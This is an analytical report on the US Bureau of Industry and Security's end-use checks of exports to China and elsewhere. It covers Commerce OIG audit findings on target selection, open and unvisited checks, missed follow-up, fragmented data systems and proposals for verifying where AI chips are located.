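A few specialists in Washington choose which foreign buyers BIS will inspect, and about a dozen employees posted abroad make most of the visits. Commerce OIG reported in 2020, and again in May 2026, that the specialists had no common method for choosing them. In mainland China, BIS needs the Chinese government's help to arrange each visit, and it says it got no such help for more than two years before October 2022.

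### How BIS chooses a buyer and makes the visit

Each year BIS issues internal guidelines on what kinds of exports its specialists should target. The guidelines cover both licensed exports and those that needed no license, so BIS can check a sale it never reviewed beforehand. Commerce OIG's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures* (2020) describes how the specialists search. For a pre-license check, they look through pending applications in CUESS. For a post-shipment verification, they search past licenses in CUESS and shipping records in a system that Customs and Border Protection uses to compare those records with law enforcement and intelligence data. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also ask BIS for a check.

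The specialist requests documents such as invoices and shipping papers, usually from the exporter or its freight company. If these don't resolve the specialist's doubts, BIS generally goes ahead with a visit. It notifies the foreign government, the company being visited or both beforehand, which may give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. After the visit, the officer sends the specialist a trip report with a recommended rating.

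In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places, plus an analyst in Canada, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The officers were in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China. If each place had at least one officer, mainland China and Hong Kong had between two and four in total. Language may be another constraint. A former BIS official told House staff that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

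Each officer also covers nearby countries. BIS sends a "Sentinel" team of two agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers. A team can make 25 to 30 checks in a week, but each of these countries gets a visit only every two to three years.

### Access to buyers in China

Some license applications for China still require a statement about the buyer from China's Ministry of Commerce, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. After the goods arrive, BIS depends on the Chinese government to schedule its visit.

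U.S. officers can generally check a shipment up to five years after export, but BIS's agreement with China sets tighter limits on timing, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024), a summary of a review by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee thought BIS could not conduct meaningful checks in China, so it wanted Commerce to renegotiate the agreement or impose greater restrictions on exports there.

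U.S. officials have announced better access before. In October 2004, the head of BIS said visits had become more routine since that year's understanding with China. But Axelrod (2023), then head of Export Enforcement, told Congress that the Chinese government had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022.

#### The October 2022 policy

On October 7, 2022, the same day it issued the chip controls, BIS began to penalize companies whose governments prevented checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* sets out the two steps:

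1. If BIS cannot make a check within 60 days of requesting it, it starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm.
2. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

Exporters cannot use license exceptions to supply a company on the Unverified List, and they must get a signed statement from the company before shipping it goods that require no license. The interagency committee can add a company to the more restrictive Entity List by majority vote.

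A company could therefore go from no listing to the Entity List in little more than four months because of its government's conduct. BIS reasoned in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) that a company it cannot check may pose a significant risk even if the company did nothing to prevent the visit. The same rule added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies.

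The threat seems to have worked. By early December 2022, Under Secretary Alan Estevez described a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after it announced the policy, and Axelrod credited the policy. In August 2023, the two governments created a group to exchange information on export control enforcement, and U.S. officials used its first meeting to explain how they expected checks to happen.

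However, China's pandemic lockdowns ended at about the same time. In 2024 Axelrod said that Chinese authorities had been more helpful since then, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). Estevez spoke when the lockdowns were only beginning to lift, which suggests that the policy had some effect of its own.

It is also unclear whether the checks had stopped completely. In the October 2022 rule, BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had verified them. According to Akin Gump, BIS had listed seven of them only that February. Either BIS verified them without a visit, or China allowed some visits before the policy began.

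### The 2020 audit of how BIS chose its checks

Commerce OIG planned to assess how well BIS ensured that foreign buyers were suitable to receive controlled goods, but narrowed the audit to whether BIS had criteria for choosing end-use checks and followed them in fiscal years 2015 through 2017. BIS had criteria, but its records were too unreliable to show whether the 3,106 checks it completed in those years met them.

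The auditors interviewed six of the seven specialists who chose the checks. Each had developed a personal method, most over many years. Some searched for particular control codes, for example, and the shipments they considered ranged from one month to three years old. Some variation made sense because the specialists covered regions with different risks. But BIS had no written procedures, so a replacement would have had to start almost from scratch.

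For each check, the specialist recorded why it was chosen, using a list of reasons in IMS-R. The auditors picked five reasons that they could test against other information in the file, such as the country or the type of goods. The recorded reason matched that information no more than 66 percent of the time. BIS therefore couldn't use these entries to learn which of its targeting priorities were helping it find problems.

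#### Searching for exports that should not have happened

The auditors also searched export records themselves, comparing buyers' names and countries with BIS's three public lists of restricted parties, and found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS reviewed 40 of them. In 39, the buyer's address differed from the listed one, and BIS already knew about the remaining match. This partly supports BIS's argument that screening every unlicensed export would take a lot of work, although a restricted company could use a new address to avoid detection.

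In a second, more productive search, the auditors found nine exports to ineligible countries under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The exception allows companies to export certain sensitive goods to 44 lower-risk countries without a license. The government's filing system should have rejected its use for any other country, but failed to do so in late 2017. Three of the nine exports produced new investigative leads. A BIS analyst had reported two of the nine in November 2017, but the system remained faulty until late February 2018.

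Commerce OIG recommended that BIS write procedures for choosing and reviewing checks, record the reasons for each choice accurately, and prepare for future failures of the filing system. BIS generally agreed but pointed out that it already gave specialists written targeting guidance. The auditors replied that this guidance did not cover the methods the specialists had developed themselves.

### The 2026 audit of controls on Russia and Belarus

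Six years later, Commerce OIG found many of the same problems. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made 2,988 end-use checks worldwide, 676 of which were listed in IMS-R as mainly related to Russia or Belarus. BIS refuses licenses for high-risk goods to both countries, so the specialists looked mainly for buyers elsewhere who might send goods on to Russia or Belarus.

The auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 checks: all 38 rated unfavorable, all 94 rated unverified, and 25 of the 544 rated favorable. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the checks, along with their supervisors.

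Most of the specialists did not know about BIS's targeting guidelines or did not use them. One looked at shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back up to five years. None had done a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. BIS had written new guides since the 2020 audit, but these explained only how to enter data in IMS-R, not how to find a suspicious shipment.

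Specialists searched for shipments mostly by hand, filtering millions of shipping records and copying the results into spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared the search to "finding a needle in a haystack." Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain systems and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

For 111 of the 157 checks, or 71 percent, IMS-R lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later supplied documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not even find the trip report. The 71 percent does not apply to all 676 checks, because the auditors deliberately included every bad result and very few good ones. The auditors also found that BIS had not always acted on bad results.

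#### What the evidence shows about targeting

BIS argued that its checks were effective because almost 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus had a result other than favorable. That figure is correct, but it combines 38 checks (6 percent) in which BIS found signs of a violation with 94 (14 percent) in which it could not establish what had happened.

Even the combined figure is weak evidence of whether the specialists chose well. A BIS official told the Senate subcommittee that about 25 percent of all end-use checks are unfavorable or unverified, which is higher than the rate for the checks BIS was defending. The comparison is rough because access and buyers differ between countries. A better test would be to also inspect a small random sample of licensed buyers and see whether the specialists' choices turned up more violations.

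The Senate subcommittee also counts far more Russia-related checks for the same two years than Commerce OIG does, 1,304 compared with 676. The most likely explanation is that Commerce OIG counted only checks labeled in IMS-R as *primarily* about Russia or Belarus.

Commerce OIG found that the specialists used inconsistent methods to select shipments, but it did not compare the shipments they chose with those they passed over, so it did not show that they had missed riskier ones. This matters for China because Commerce OIG left selection out of its June 2026 audit and referred readers to the Russia and Belarus audit instead. BIS lacked common procedures for end-use checks in general, so its selection in China was probably inconsistent too, but Commerce OIG has not published a test of it.

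#### The six recommendations

| | What Commerce OIG recommended | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write detailed policy on how to choose, document and supervise checks | Agreed |
| 2 | Train specialists and supervisors to follow it | Agreed |
| 3 | Study the cost of replacing manual searches with automated tools | Disagreed |
| 4 | Introduce a systematic way to choose shipments, using warning signs and trend reports | Agreed |
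| 5 | Make sure supervisors confirm that staff have acted on bad results before closing a check | Agreed |
| 6 | Assess how many high-risk shipments BIS needs to check | Disagreed |

BIS called the cost study redundant because it was already working on automated tools, "pending available funding." Commerce OIG counted this as carrying out the recommendation, which was generous because BIS had not said what the tools would cost or when it would have them.

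The disagreement over the sixth recommendation is more important. BIS said the right number of checks depends on the administration's priorities and on whether officers can get access. It also argued that an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush.

Commerce OIG had asked for an assessment of how many end-use checks BIS needed, not for a quota. Without that assessment, BIS has no clear basis for deciding how many officers to request from Congress. Access is a constraint, particularly in China, and a quota could lead officers to favor easy visits, but the auditors pointed out that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

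### How many exports to China BIS checks

Commerce OIG's June 2026 audit reports how many post-shipment verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five years. The last column expresses the auditors' figures as odds.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Share of exports | One check per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 24,600 exports |
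| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 10,300 exports |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 0.0069% | 14,600 exports |

The number of approved checks in the table almost quadrupled between fiscal 2022 and 2023, which fits BIS's account of better access after October 2022. But BIS also approved 146 verifications in fiscal 2021 and 2022, when China was supposedly allowing none on the mainland. Many of these may have been in Hong Kong, which the table doesn't separate from the mainland. BIS may also have carried some out later or rated them unverified without a visit. A few of the approved checks never took place.

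#### Why this is not the rate for chips

The export figures come from unpublished government trade data that count a shipment of soybeans the same as a shipment of servers. Commerce OIG used these figures in a comparison for China, although BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the Russia and Belarus audit because most U.S. exports are outside its jurisdiction and many carry little risk.

Calculating the share of licensed shipments that were checked would require the number of licensed shipments and the number of checks made on them, and Commerce OIG published neither. Its 2024 audit does allow a rough upper limit on the share of licenses checked, because it counted 17,801 approved applications involving China over five years, or about 3,560 a year. BIS approved 230 post-shipment verifications in fiscal years 2020 through 2022. If each had concerned a different license, BIS would have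 checked about 2 percent of the licenses issued in those three years, assuming the five-year average applied.

The true share was probably lower, because BIS also checks unlicensed exports and may visit the same buyer more than once. Still, 2 percent is hundreds of times the rate for all exports, so the rate depends heavily on which exports are counted in the denominator.

The rate for advanced chips could be higher or lower than for other licensed goods. Shipments are also a poor unit for measuring it, because one data center can hold thousands of chips from many deliveries. A single visit there could cover more of the trade than dozens of visits to small buyers, if the officer could account for the chips.

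### More checks or better-chosen ones

The Senate subcommittee's staff wanted Congress to give BIS more money, partly so it could make more checks. They reported that funding for BIS's core export control work, adjusted for inflation, had stayed essentially flat since 2010, while exports subject to license requirements had risen about 126 percent since 2014. BIS officials told the staff they would make significantly more checks if they could hire more officers.

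GAO, however, found that BIS's total funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, an increase of $97 million. GAO's figure is not adjusted for inflation and covers the whole bureau, including a new office that does not work on export controls. But BIS spent some of the recent money on enforcing controls against Russia, so calling its enforcement budget "flat" is too simple.

The subcommittee's best evidence concerns Armenia and Georgia, through which companies were suspected of sending American chips to Russia. Exports to Armenia from four large U.S. chip companies were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, yet BIS made only five checks there in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia. The small number of checks is partly due to limited resources, since Sentinel trips have no budget of their own. But it also raises doubts about BIS's priorities, because one more week-long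 trip could have added 25 checks to a worldwide total of almost 3,000.

BIS is now likely to get more overseas officers. In June 2025 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that BIS wanted to go from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). For fiscal 2027 BIS has asked for 40 more, which would bring the number from 25 to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The 25 may include unfilled posts.

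BIS will also have more places to watch. Its November chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added license requirements for five countries, only one of which, Singapore, had a resident officer in 2024.

In mainland China, more officers will help only if the government gives them access. BIS already had officers in Beijing and Hong Kong by 2020, so the jump in checks in fiscal 2023 probably came more from better access than from new posts. BIS also could not realistically hire enough people to inspect a large share of all exports. Checking 1 percent of those sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024 would have taken almost 18,000 visits, about 12 times the number BIS made worldwide in 2023. In the 1990s, Congress required checks on every fast computer, with poor results in China.

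#### Locating chips remotely

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends reserving on-site inspections, which are effective but expensive, for high-risk exports. For other exports, auditors could inspect the site by live video, directing an employee of the buyer through the building. This is cheaper but easier to fake, including with AI-generated video.

Another method estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a request, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most about 1,000 kilometers each way, so the chip must be within that distance of the server. A slow reply is much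 weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion can also delay it.

Avellar suggests using this as a first test, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. The first test cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips have to be running to reply.

The method is better suited to detecting smuggling into China than to checking licensed buyers there. A quick reply to a server in Shanghai would show that a chip meant to be in Malaysia was in China. But even a one-millisecond reply places a chip only within about 100 kilometers of the server, so the test could miss a move from a licensed data center to a military laboratory in the same city. It also would not show whether the laboratory was renting the chip over the internet. An inspector visiting the data center could discover the move, but would need the company's customer records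 to investigate the rental.

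## Closing end-use checks and acting on bad results

After an officer visits a foreign buyer, BIS staff in Washington must rate the result, close the case and, if the result was bad, flag the buyer or refer it for investigation. On June 23, 2026, Commerce OIG reported that BIS had left much of this work unfinished for China and Hong Kong. Of the 642 post-shipment verifications BIS approved there in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, 99 were still open months or years later. For at least 23 of them, nobody had made the visit.

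### What BIS must do after a visit

The specialist who arranged the check enters the officer's result in IMS-R and submits it to a supervisor, who decides the final rating and closes the case.

| Rating | What the officer found | Specialist must submit within | Required follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the goods as the license and the regulations require | 10 days | None |
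| Unfavorable | Signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion to someone else | 5 days | Open an investigative lead, if there is none, and add the party to the watch list |
| Unverified | No conclusion, for example because the buyer would not cooperate or the officer could not find the goods | 5 days | Add the party to the watch list |

An investigative lead starts a preliminary inquiry into whether someone broke the rules and whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. Under BIS's guidance, the specialist may also nominate the party for the public Unverified List after an unverified result, depending on the circumstances.

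Both deadlines run from the day the specialist receives the officer's results. The audit cites no deadline for the visit itself, so a check that nobody carries out is never overdue under these rules.

### The 99 open checks

| | Checks | Share of all approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 642 | 100% |
| Closed | 543 | 85% |
| Open, visit never made | 23 | 4% |
| Open, not closed on time | 76 | 12% |

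Of the 76 checks in the last row, 38 had been open for less than a year, 30 for one to two years, and eight for longer, including two for more than four years. In most of these cases the officer had done the work, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to the supervisor.

Commerce OIG says only that "most" of the 76 visits happened, which implies that some did not, so more than 23 visits may be missing. The audit gives no processing times for the 543 closed checks, some of which BIS may have closed late.

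#### The visits nobody made

The 23 unvisited shipments were worth $1,750,091 in total. The goods were of concern because of national security, weapons of mass destruction, military buyers or earlier suspicions.

The auditors did not explain why each visit did not happen. They recommended that supervisors confirm that specialists have told officers to make the visits, which suggests that some requests never left Washington. If the Chinese government or the buyer had blocked a visit, BIS should have rated the check unverified and put the buyer on the watch list.

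When BIS does not request a check, it also weakens its October 2022 policy on blocked visits, because the 60-day countdown to a public listing starts only once BIS requests one.

When the auditors pointed out the 23 cases, BIS put notices in IMS-R so that the buyers would get extra scrutiny before receiving more U.S. goods. The audit does not mention any belated visits. It may have been too late to check older shipments to the mainland, because BIS's agreement with China limits how long after export a check can happen.

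### Bad results without follow-up

In the 76 late cases, specialists failed to open an investigative lead for five and failed to add the Chinese parties to the watch list for 13. The two groups may overlap, since an unfavorable rating requires both steps. After the auditors raised the 13 cases, BIS added the parties to the watch list, opened leads, or did both.

These numbers can't be turned into a failure rate because Commerce OIG did not publish how many of the 76 had bad results. It also reported missed follow-up only for open checks. The Russia and Belarus audit, published seven weeks earlier, shows that BIS can miss these steps on closed checks too. There Commerce OIG reviewed every check with a bad result from fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

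- Of 38 unfavorable checks, 7 had no investigative lead (18 percent). BIS said its specialists should have opened them, and blamed poor oversight or the fact that staff had taken other action instead.
- Of 94 unverified checks, 34 involved parties that were missing from the watch list when the auditors asked about them (36 percent). BIS then added 19 of these parties, but 15 remained off the list.
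- Only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to a place on the Unverified List. Specialists said they should have nominated the parties in another 19.

BIS told the auditors that a party should go on the watch list within days. The slowest addition took 706 days. The auditors counted 26 of the 94 as timely, but they seem to have allowed up to 60 days, because their next category starts at 60 days. The number could be lower by BIS's standard.

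One of the parties that specialists failed to nominate for the Unverified List was a company supposedly based in Hong Kong. It did not answer BIS's request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover for the specialist's failure to nominate it. Without a listing, the company's other American suppliers got no public warning.

#### What the delays may have cost

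A late rating matters most when the same buyer seeks more goods. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, so it could decide several new applications involving that buyer while a check stayed open for a year. A licensing officer might approve them all without knowing that a colleague had already found signs of diversion.

Neither audit identifies a shipment that BIS would have stopped if it had closed an end-use check on time. For the June audit, Commerce could have searched CUESS for the parties missing from the watch list and counted the licenses they received during the delay. Commerce OIG wrote only that foreign companies "may have continued" to receive U.S. goods without proper verification, which is a real risk.

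It is also unclear how often a bad result leads to a penalty. Commerce OIG had planned to examine this for Russia and Belarus, but dropped the question because cases generally take four to five years and BIS had closed only 7 of the 290 it opened during the audited period.

Recent allegations about chip smuggling concern this later stage. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quoted a source who said that such cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. A month earlier, former officials had made similar allegations in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. If the allegations are true, closing checks faster would give BIS's agents more leads but would not ensure that the department lets them pursue the evidence. No published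 audit has tested the allegations.

### Why managers did not notice

BIS's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The bureau had no routine for tracking a check from approval to closure, although the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-123 requires agencies to maintain controls over their operations.

A BIS supervisor partly blamed IMS-R for overdue checks because the system cannot send reminders. Supervisors had to open the records one at a time to find late cases. BIS had no plans to add reminders because it intended to replace the system.

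This explains why the backlog was easy to miss, but it is a weak excuse for missing it for years. Even in fiscal 2023, the busiest year, BIS approved only 238 verifications for China and Hong Kong. That is fewer than five a week, which a supervisor could have tracked in a spreadsheet.

The auditors had already warned BIS in March 2020 that some checks had stayed open for years because no supervisor had given them a final rating. BIS agreed to write better guides for its staff, and the guide that contains the 5-day and 10-day deadlines dates from that November. The deadlines were therefore in writing for almost the whole audited period, but supervisors did not routinely check whether specialists met them.

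Workload may have contributed to the backlog. In fiscal 2023, approved checks for China and Hong Kong almost quadrupled, while checks related to Russia and Belarus rose from 174 to 502. BIS blamed heavy workload for its late watch-list additions in the Russia and Belarus cases, but the June audit doesn't discuss this explanation for China. It also doesn't break down the 99 open checks by year of approval, which would help show whether the backlog grew when the number of checks jumped. The auditors interviewed one specialist and some supervisors to find out why checks had stayed open.

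### BIS's objection to the main finding

Commerce OIG concluded that BIS had failed to take "adequate action" to enforce its rules on exports to China and Hong Kong. In a reply dated May 8, 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler objected to this wording because end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. He agreed that the checks needed improvement and said the current administration was fixing weaknesses left by the last one. The audited period began in October 2019, during the first Trump administration.

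The auditors accepted that BIS also enforces the rules in other ways, but they kept their wording because end-use checks are BIS's main way of verifying that goods have not been diverted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has taken plenty of other enforcement action. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar year 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025. One of its largest cases ended in a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, which had sold chip-design software and hardware to restricted parties in China.

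These figures are less useful as a measure of enforcement in China. They cover the whole world, and the convictions BIS lists include people who smuggled guns to Mexico. A single settlement, with Cadence, made up almost 90 percent of BIS's administrative penalties in 2025. Since cases take years, much of the work behind the 2025 total probably began under earlier leadership. Above all, BIS can penalize an American exporter without learning where the goods are now.

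The annual report also lists 1,840 completed end-use checks in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of about 1,500 a year in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It does not give the number completed in China. The total also leaves out checks that BIS approved but never finished, the kind the auditors found.

BIS is right that the auditors' conclusion is broader than their evidence. They examined one enforcement tool and did not assess BIS's investigations, seizures or penalties in China. But BIS did not dispute any of the figures on open checks or missed follow-up.

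### The two recommendations

BIS accepted both recommendations. The first is for supervisors to routinely track each verification from approval to closure, confirming that specialists have asked an officer to make the visit, submitted the results on time and opened any required lead.

The second is that supervisors report to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who oversees this work. These reports should cover the status of every approved verification, including open ones, and whether staff have completed the follow-up after bad results.

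For the first recommendation, BIS said it would work with its chief information officer's staff to set up the controls. On the second, it departed slightly from the recommendation by promising to regularly update the Assistant Secretary on the "outcomes" of verifications. An update limited to outcomes would leave out the 23 missing visits, which have no outcomes to report, though BIS may not have meant the word so narrowly.

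Neither recommendation includes setting a deadline for BIS to make a visit or having it go back to the 23 buyers. A supervisor who follows every case could still notice a delayed visit, but would have to decide how much delay is too much.

Regular reports to senior officials could also affect exporters. Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, argues that agencies usually respond to findings like these with closer monitoring and tougher enforcement, because leaders who see unresolved cases want to show results. Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank who now advises companies as a lawyer, draws on experience and offers no data, but the argument is plausible. The same pressure could lead staff to close cases quickly without examining them properly, so supervisors would need to review the evidence as well as the dates.

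### Were any of the goods chips?

The public version of the audit divides the 23 unvisited shipments into ten categories but blacks out the category names. The auditors list semiconductors among the technologies targeted by China's military modernization, so some of the goods could have been chips or chipmaking equipment. The values give only a rough idea of what the goods were.

| | Checks | Total value | Average per check |
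|---|---|---|---|
| The three most valuable categories | 7 | $1,420,557 | about $203,000 |
| The other seven categories | 16 | $329,534 | about $21,000 |
| All ten | 23 | $1,750,091 | about $76,000 |

Among categories with more than one check, the highest average was $332,000, for a category with two checks. These amounts could pay for a small order of chips, but equally for laboratory instruments or machine parts. They are far too small for a large AI data center. By comparison, prosecutors in the Super Micro smuggling case, which BIS helped investigate, accuse three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

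A cheap shipment can still do harm if it contains a component that matters to a weapons program. But even if all 23 shipments had contained AI chips, they would have added little to China's computing power.

The audit's time frame is a bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions about chips. The audit covers checks approved up to September 30, 2024, more than a year before BIS began case-by-case review of the H200. Officers had few licensed sales of advanced chips to check because the presumption of denial still applied and the H20 did not yet need a license.

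The audit shows how BIS handled the results of its visits before the H200 sales began, so it contains no evidence on how BIS checks H200 buyers. Those checks will rely on the same steps unless BIS changes them. If a specialist does not submit a bad result, a Chinese cloud company could obtain a second large order before anyone flags the first.

Commerce OIG set aside the part of the audit on how BIS selects checks for items restricted from export to China, and it might still publish findings on that. Its list of audits shows none on BIS dated between July 23 and November 16, 2026. The auditors may have found no problem, or they may not have finished. The only BIS project in Commerce OIG's March 2026 work plan concerns advanced computing exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

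## Data quality and computer systems

Commerce OIG could count the open end-use checks in China and Hong Kong because BIS records them in IMS-R. Counting chips would be much harder because the records of what BIS approved, what the exporter shipped and what an inspector found are in three separate systems, and the other departments' advice is in a fourth. A project to move BIS's licensing onto a shared system began in 2010, but BIS never completed the move.

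### Tracing a licensed chip

| Record | System | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Application | CUESS | The item, its control code, quantity, unit price, stated use and parties |
| Other departments' advice | USXPORTS | Whether they wanted approval, denial or conditions |
| License | CUESS | What the exporter may ship, to whom and under what conditions |
| Shipment filing | Automated Commercial Environment, the government's system for reporting imports and exports | What the exporter reported sending |
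| End-use check | IMS-R and sometimes specialists' own files | What the officer found and how BIS rated it |
| Follow-up | IMS-R and BIS's watch list | Whether BIS opened an investigative lead or flagged the buyer |

To connect these records, an auditor would need an identifier that appears in all of them, such as a license number, and would still have to do much of the matching by hand. For example, to check whether BIS had kept a condition that Defense requested, an auditor would have to compare the advice in USXPORTS with the final license in CUESS. One system is classified and the other is not, which GAO said hinders information sharing.

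The link between shipments and inspections is also weak. For end-use checks, BIS uses a system it originally designed to track investigations. Specialists have to type in the details of each shipment because they can't load them from the export data, and the system can't combine data from several sources. Commerce OIG concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

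Before a visit, specialists try to get a copy of the license and its conditions from the exporter, even though BIS issued the license. They are not required to do so. BIS's guidelines require a trip report in IMS-R but do not explicitly require shipping records or evidence from the site. A file can therefore contain a favorable rating without showing which conditions the officer checked.

Suppose BIS licenses a Shanghai cloud company to receive 10,000 H200s. The number in CUESS is a maximum, so the exporter may ship fewer or none. The shipment filing shows how many chips the exporter reported sending, but not how many arrived. If an officer counts 4,000 chips at the site, the trip report can confirm that they were there that day, but not whether more were delivered or any were transferred later. None of these records would necessarily show who was renting the chips over the internet.

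Assessing the combined exports to many buyers is also a problem. In 2005 Commerce OIG found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked the systems and resources to analyze the cumulative effect of the chemical and biological exports it had licensed. BIS's public statistics are still mostly counts of its own work. The main text of its fiscal 2025 annual report gives the number of post-shipment verifications (1,786 worldwide) but not the number of advanced chips delivered to any country.

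### What the reliability tests cover

In its audits of license approvals, Russia and Belarus controls, and checks in China, Commerce OIG used the same sentence to describe BIS's computer data as "sufficiently reliable to support the findings and conclusions in this report." That judgment covers only how each audit used the data, and the same system may be useless for answering other questions.

For the China audit, Commerce OIG needed to know which verifications BIS had approved and which were still open. IMS-R is a good source for this because BIS approves and closes them there. Missing photographs or invoices would not change the number of open cases. But in 2020, Commerce OIG could not determine from IMS-R why BIS had chosen particular checks, because the recorded reasons were too inaccurate.

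In the Russia and Belarus audit, Commerce OIG accepted the IMS-R data as reliable, while reporting as a finding that 71 percent of the files it reviewed lacked supporting documents. It reviewed few of the 544 checks that BIS had rated favorable, so that total is a reliable count of BIS's ratings but does not prove that 544 buyers were following the rules.

The China audit also used export totals from outside IMS-R. A note describes them as "raw, unpublished export data" from the Automated Commercial Environment. The audit's reliability statement covers only IMS-R, and its description of methods mentions no test of the export data. Outsiders can't reproduce the totals from published figures.

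The auditors used the export totals to show that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports to China and Hong Kong each year, and ordinary errors in the raw data could not change that conclusion. Even in fiscal 2023, the year with the most checks, the export total would have to be about 80 times too high for the true share to reach 1 percent.

The same totals do not show how many controlled chips reached which users, because they do not separate chips from other goods and a single export can contain one chip or thousands. The audit report refers to a percentage of "items exported," but its table counts exports. To track the chips, BIS would need the number delivered under each license, matched to the buyer's site and updated whenever chips moved.

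### The attempt to create a single licensing system

In its 1999 review, Commerce OIG found that ECASS, the system BIS then used to process applications, had major limitations and needed replacing. Commerce OIG (2002) later examined BIS's efforts to modernize its licensing system and whether BIS had considered a single system for the federal government. BIS did not retire ECASS until December 2014.

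A single export licensing system was one goal of the export control reforms that President Obama began in 2009. In October 2010, BIS agreed to move its licensing to USXPORTS, a system run by the Defense Technology Security Administration. The move was supposed to cost about $1.3 million and finish by February 2012. Commerce OIG's *Full Transition to the Nation's Single Export Licensing System Is Uncertain* (2016) describes the problems with the move.

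BIS had stored 15 years of records inconsistently in an outdated database, and preparing them for the move took an extra six months and $291,000. The project was also poorly coordinated. Different groups of BIS employees made informal and inconsistent requests for changes, and BIS did not replace its full-time project manager, who left after nine months. By December 2012 BIS had accepted only 23 percent of the functions Defense had built for it, and work stopped for more than a year.

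The agencies tried again in 2014. BIS's testers reported 121 problems, but Defense agreed that only 22 percent needed correcting. It attributed 27 percent to the testers' unfamiliarity with the system, called 26 percent new requirements, and said 16 percent were features working as designed. The rest needed more information or fell into several categories.

The auditors later examined 12 of the 121 problems and found that Defense had fixed 10. BIS's list was therefore out of date, but the auditors had not chosen the 12 at random, so their result does not show how many of the others remained unresolved. Neither agency fully understood what still needed to be done. The two agencies had met only twice in the seven months after testing ended.

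In September 2014, the month work stopped again, Commerce OIG recommended a contingency plan for completing the move and covering any extra costs. BIS instead moved its licensing in October 2014 to a backup it had built in CUESS. ECASS was expensive to run and had significant security weaknesses, so BIS had reason to want a backup.

A year later the two agencies introduced a link that let other departments review BIS's applications in USXPORTS. Defense had not yet approved an automatic transfer between the unclassified and classified systems, so staff moved the data by hand three times a day. BIS had spent nearly $2.6 million on the original project, about twice the planned amount. It estimated that the link would cost another $1.27 million to develop and run for its first five months.

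Commerce OIG found that BIS had not compared the costs and benefits of keeping CUESS with those of moving fully to USXPORTS, and recommended that it do so. The audit did not show that USXPORTS would suit BIS better. OIG also recommended joint teams with shared responsibility for future projects involving other agencies. BIS agreed to both recommendations.

The backup was still BIS's main licensing system in June 2025, when GAO reported that the reviewing departments lacked ready access to information about applications. The original project should have given them that access.

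### Protecting the records

Auditors must also consider whether someone could steal or change the records. In October 2015, Commerce OIG published a security audit of IMS-R and another important BIS system. BIS had left basic weaknesses unfixed for more than five years and had no complete inventory of the systems' components, according to Nextgov's *BIS dinged on cyber posture by Commerce IG* (2015).

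Commerce OIG tested BIS's defenses again between May 2024 and April 2025 by simulating intrusions into three networks. *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that BIS did not detect the activity until the auditors deliberately set off alerts, and that on one network it detected nothing. BIS's response did not end the auditors' access, and they removed more than 100,000 fictitious records containing personal and business information.

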